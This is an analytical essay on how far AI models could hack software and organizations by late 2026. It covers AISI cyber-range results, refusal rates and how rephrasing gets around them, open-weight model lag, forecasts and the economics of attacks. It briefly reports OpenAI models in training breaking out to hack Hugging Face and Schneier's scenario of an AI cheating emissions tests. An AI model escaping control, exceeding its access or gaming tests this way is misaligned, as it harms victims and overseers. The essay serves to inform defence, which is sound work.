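AI cannot hack everything yet. Wong's title could mean that AI can find a flaw in any program, that it can break into any organization, or that attackers will use it so widely that hardly anybody escapes. By December 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws in many kinds of software and had broken into a well-protected test network, but the recorded harm was much smaller than those results might suggest.

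### Any program

No experiment can show that AI will find a flaw in every program, because there is always another program to try. Still, it is reasonable to bet that AI will find one in any ordinary program. Mowshowitz quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, who heard from a researcher one Friday that news of a flaw in PHP was coming. That night, Lorenc's team gave a leading AI model a basic instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same flaw. The hint helped by telling them which program to search, but the flaw had been there for 14 years.

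The most thoroughly protected systems are harder to hack. The testing company Irregular tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a range of targets and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On shorter tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, it averaged 100%, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks can't measure ability beyond a perfect score, so the hardened targets are now the more useful measure.

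A model can get OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", without being able to hack everything. It qualifies if it can build working zero-day exploits for *many* hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

But an attacker doesn't need a flaw in every program. Suppose AI can find a usable flaw in only 5% of programs, and the hospital group runs 200. At least one of them almost certainly has such a flaw:

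1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ > 0.9999

If outsiders can reach only ten of the programs, the chance that they can reach a flawed one falls to 40%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

AI could therefore be able to break into nearly every organization long before it could find a flaw in every program.

### Any organization

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by using simulated company networks called *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and weak defenses. Its designers planted a 32-step path to the goal, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack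 In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. The models started on a connected machine with no login details. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the research network's main administrator password, and AISI told them only this goal.

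| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses | Weak | Strong, but automatic only |
| Planted route | 32 steps | None |
| First success announced | April 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| Successful runs | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours; GPT-6.2 Astra: 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | GPT-6 Astra: $429; GPT-6.2 Astra: $168 |

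GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, or roughly $10 an hour. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

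Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the model can beat this network reliably. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would manage such a streak only about once in 20 tries:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

But every run was against the same network, so the streak doesn't give a success rate for other companies.

### How a real company differs

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets the public do with them. In tests with requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. If each try were independent, somebody who rephrased a forbidden request five times would still get an answer 36% of the time:

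1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36

A break-in takes a long series of requests, though, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The safeguards probably stop casual attackers more often than patient ones.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alarms. This may be its most important difference from a well-run company, because the models are not especially stealthy. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. But detecting an intruder helps only if someone responds in time, and the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure's 19-hour delay in September was longer than a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

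The models also had more access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that an error in the router's settings let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. The test therefore shows little about whether the models could have got through the outer defenses. It is still relevant to real companies because they also make setup errors, and intruders often start with a stolen password.

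The network was also easier to attack because its machines lacked the latest patches and because AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets. The feature had worked badly in the simulation. But Zero Energy had no forgotten old programs and no employees to deceive, which give real attackers extra ways in. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now depend on and which would have given the models different problems to solve.

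Many hospitals probably have weaker defenses than Zero Energy. So the best models could probably break into most ordinary organizations if nobody interfered, but it is not yet known whether they could beat an alert security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treated the result as important for everyone. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

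### When criminals get the same ability

OpenAI can close an attacker's account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared such models with the best closed ones on 70 short tasks and on the institute's ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. The best open-weight models were therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

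GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were also cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither of the cheaper models finished the attack. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. DeepSeek V4-Pro also refused some of the short tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again.

If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is a rough guess, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox in October suggest that open-weight models are keeping up on at least some tasks.

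Attackers may not have to wait for a better model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US contractor tested the models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work, closed the gap. A ranking of models alone can therefore make the weaker ones look safer than they are.

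### Predictions of a hostile internet

In October, Mowshowitz wrote that people at a small conference were discussing a future event called "The Hackening". Many of them predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some worried that people might have to assume attackers controlled any phone connected to it, and several recommended preparing for cuts in power, water and supplies. Mowshowitz advised readers to take basic precautions but not to panic.

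The people at one small conference may not be typical of security experts, but several others have made similar forecasts. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, expects every week to feel like a crisis for a couple of years. Azhar (2026), in *The internet’s Wuhan moment*, agrees and thinks the internet that survives will be safer but less open. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure. Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, wrote that things would get much worse before they got better and that "we need to hold on for ~18 months".

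| Forecast | Made in | Can be judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Severely hostile internet within 6–12 months (conference participants) | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| About 18 difficult months (Clinton) | October 2026 | April 2028 |
| A couple of years of weekly crises (Prince) | October 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Possible unprecedented rise in UK incidents within months (Horne) | November 2026 | During 2027 |
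| AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC) | November 2026 | November 2028 |

Horne's forecast is the easiest to check because the NCSC counts incidents. "Severely hostile" is so vague that people could still disagree about it in October 2027.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is more interested in who is to blame. *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (Häggström, 2026) objected to Clinton's remark that "it was always going to be this way". Häggström argued that the companies saw the danger coming and could have avoided it by not building stronger models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned about his company's models in January, and in April Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. In July, OpenAI models that were still in training broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Häggström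 also found it plausible that the world could lose the entire internet within months.

The danger was foreseeable, but one company may not have been able to avoid it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped, developers a few months behind might have reached the same point anyway. But a few extra months would have helped defenders, and the developers behind might have moved more slowly without leaders to copy. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk that a pause would make sense if every American and Chinese lab joined, but that he doesn't expect this to happen.

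In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) expects AI to find loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and politics as well as in software. Somebody might ask an AI to search the world's tax laws for profitable loopholes. An AI might also exploit a loophole by accident while doing an ordinary job, which Schneier considers worse because people might not notice. Volkswagen's engineers once programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI told to maximize an engine's performance and pass the test might invent the same trick without anyone asking it to cheat.

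A legislature can take years to close a loophole, longer than even the hospital group takes to patch its software. But loopholes are harder for AI to test than software flaws. An agent can run an exploit a thousand times on a copy of a program, whereas it may not be clear whether a tax scheme works until a judge rules on it.

### Who gains in the long run?

Renaud Feil, who runs the French security-testing company Synacktiv, argues in *AI, hacking and the end of the world* (2026) that AI could favor defenders. Hackers have long believed that attack takes skill and defense takes money. AI costs money and is meant to replace skill, so Feil reasons that it should help the side that has money. Earlier tools offer a precedent. Microsoft began a major security effort in 2002, and automatic programs that search for flaws became widespread in the following decade. Attackers could use many of the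 same tools, yet flaws in heavily checked software became harder to find and exploit.

The argument is strongest when the defender searches first, because most of the flaws an attacker could later find with the same model will already be fixed. A software maker also pays for the search only once, no matter how many customers it protects.

Feil's argument about money has weakened as AI has become cheaper, because at $168 for a whole network, a criminal doesn't have to be rich. Feil also says the benefit is limited to organizations with money, especially those that already employ skilled people, and wonders why large AI companies still make basic security mistakes.

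Saxe offers evidence that defenders have gained more from AI than attackers so far. Defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers have mostly relied on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws. Saxe therefore thinks the US government should not have delayed the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6 over their hacking ability.

Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, expects the opposite. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that the two sides differ mainly in the consequences of failure. An attacker whose AI makes 1,000 attempts can ignore 997 failures if three succeed, but a defender whose AI makes one bad change may shut down a hospital. Defenders also have to protect old equipment that is hard to fix. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*,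 the NCSC's Dave Chismon similarly argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Both sides could be right about different organizations. Feil's argument applies well to a browser whose maker can search the code and update every copy, while Ellis's applies well to an airport computer running Windows XP. A hospital uses both kinds of software, and an intruder can attack the older kind.

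### Harm recorded so far

In September, software makers were releasing record numbers of patches, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. As of November 3, experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the number of new flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC also said that attackers had used no new weaknesses, and that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones were keeping their costs down.

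Without a number, it is hard to know how serious the rise was, because an increase from five cases to 50 would be marked, but so would one from 500 to 800. Saxe pointed out that researchers can't directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and wants to set up an organization to estimate it. For now, there is no reliable estimate of the share of breaches that involved AI.

According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the autumn, the largest theft of its kind. AI may have had nothing to do with it. The size of the theft isn't evidence that AI helped, because thieves had stolen huge sums from exchanges before capable agents existed.

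AI's role is better established in some other cases, including the PaperCut campaign and the attack on Hugging Face. Azhar reported that, according to Microsoft, a group aligned with the Chinese state had used a swarm of AI agents to break into accounts. Artex, a program that runs attacks with AI agents, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission. These cases show that AI-run attacks can work on real organizations, but none is known to have cost its victims nearly as much as the Binance theft did.

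Much of the harm that organizations suffer would happen even with faster patching. In more than two-thirds of the breaches where Verizon knew the method, attackers got in without exploiting a vulnerability, for instance by using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. When AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A thief who has a receptionist's password can read Frontdesk's appointments no matter how quickly the clinic patches.

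### What limits attackers besides skill

Cheap agents largely make up for the shortage of skilled hackers that Wong described in June, but a criminal also has to make a profit. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a small clinic, and a 10% chance that the clinic then pays a ransom of $5,000. The expected income from one attempt is:

0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $250

A human expert who spent 20 hours on the attack at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the clinic wouldn't be worth attacking. An agent that cost $168 would leave an average profit of $82 per attempt. But after a break-in, somebody has to find the valuable data, negotiate with the clinic and hide the money. If that takes an hour at $100, it costs an average of $50 per attempt and leaves only $32. If it takes ten hours, the thief loses an average of $418 per attempt.

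Once breaking in takes little effort, attackers are limited mainly by the work that follows, such as sorting stolen files and writing to victims. The PaperCut campaign, for example, led to hundreds of break-ins but no known ransom. AI can probably do more of this follow-up work in future. Small clinics that were never worth a skilled criminal's time would then become targets.

The risk of getting caught also holds some criminals back, and attacking hundreds of organizations at once attracts more investigators than attacking one. That risk matters less to people whose own governments won't arrest them. Ellis argued that Chinese state operations stopped putting stealth first around 2019 or 2020 and now return after defenders find them. Governments also don't need each break-in to pay for itself. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster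 and more efficient but not to change their goals much, so spies will probably keep looking for secrets rather than ransoms.

Causing physical damage is harder still. Security experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, and Saxe thinks it never came partly because people can often run physical systems by hand. When Russian hackers cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, operators switched to manual control and restored it after about four hours. Saxe doesn't know whether large numbers of AI agents, combined with a military attack, could do lasting damage. The strongest states already have skilled hackers, so they may gain less from AI than weaker states, which could use agents instead of spending a decade training people.
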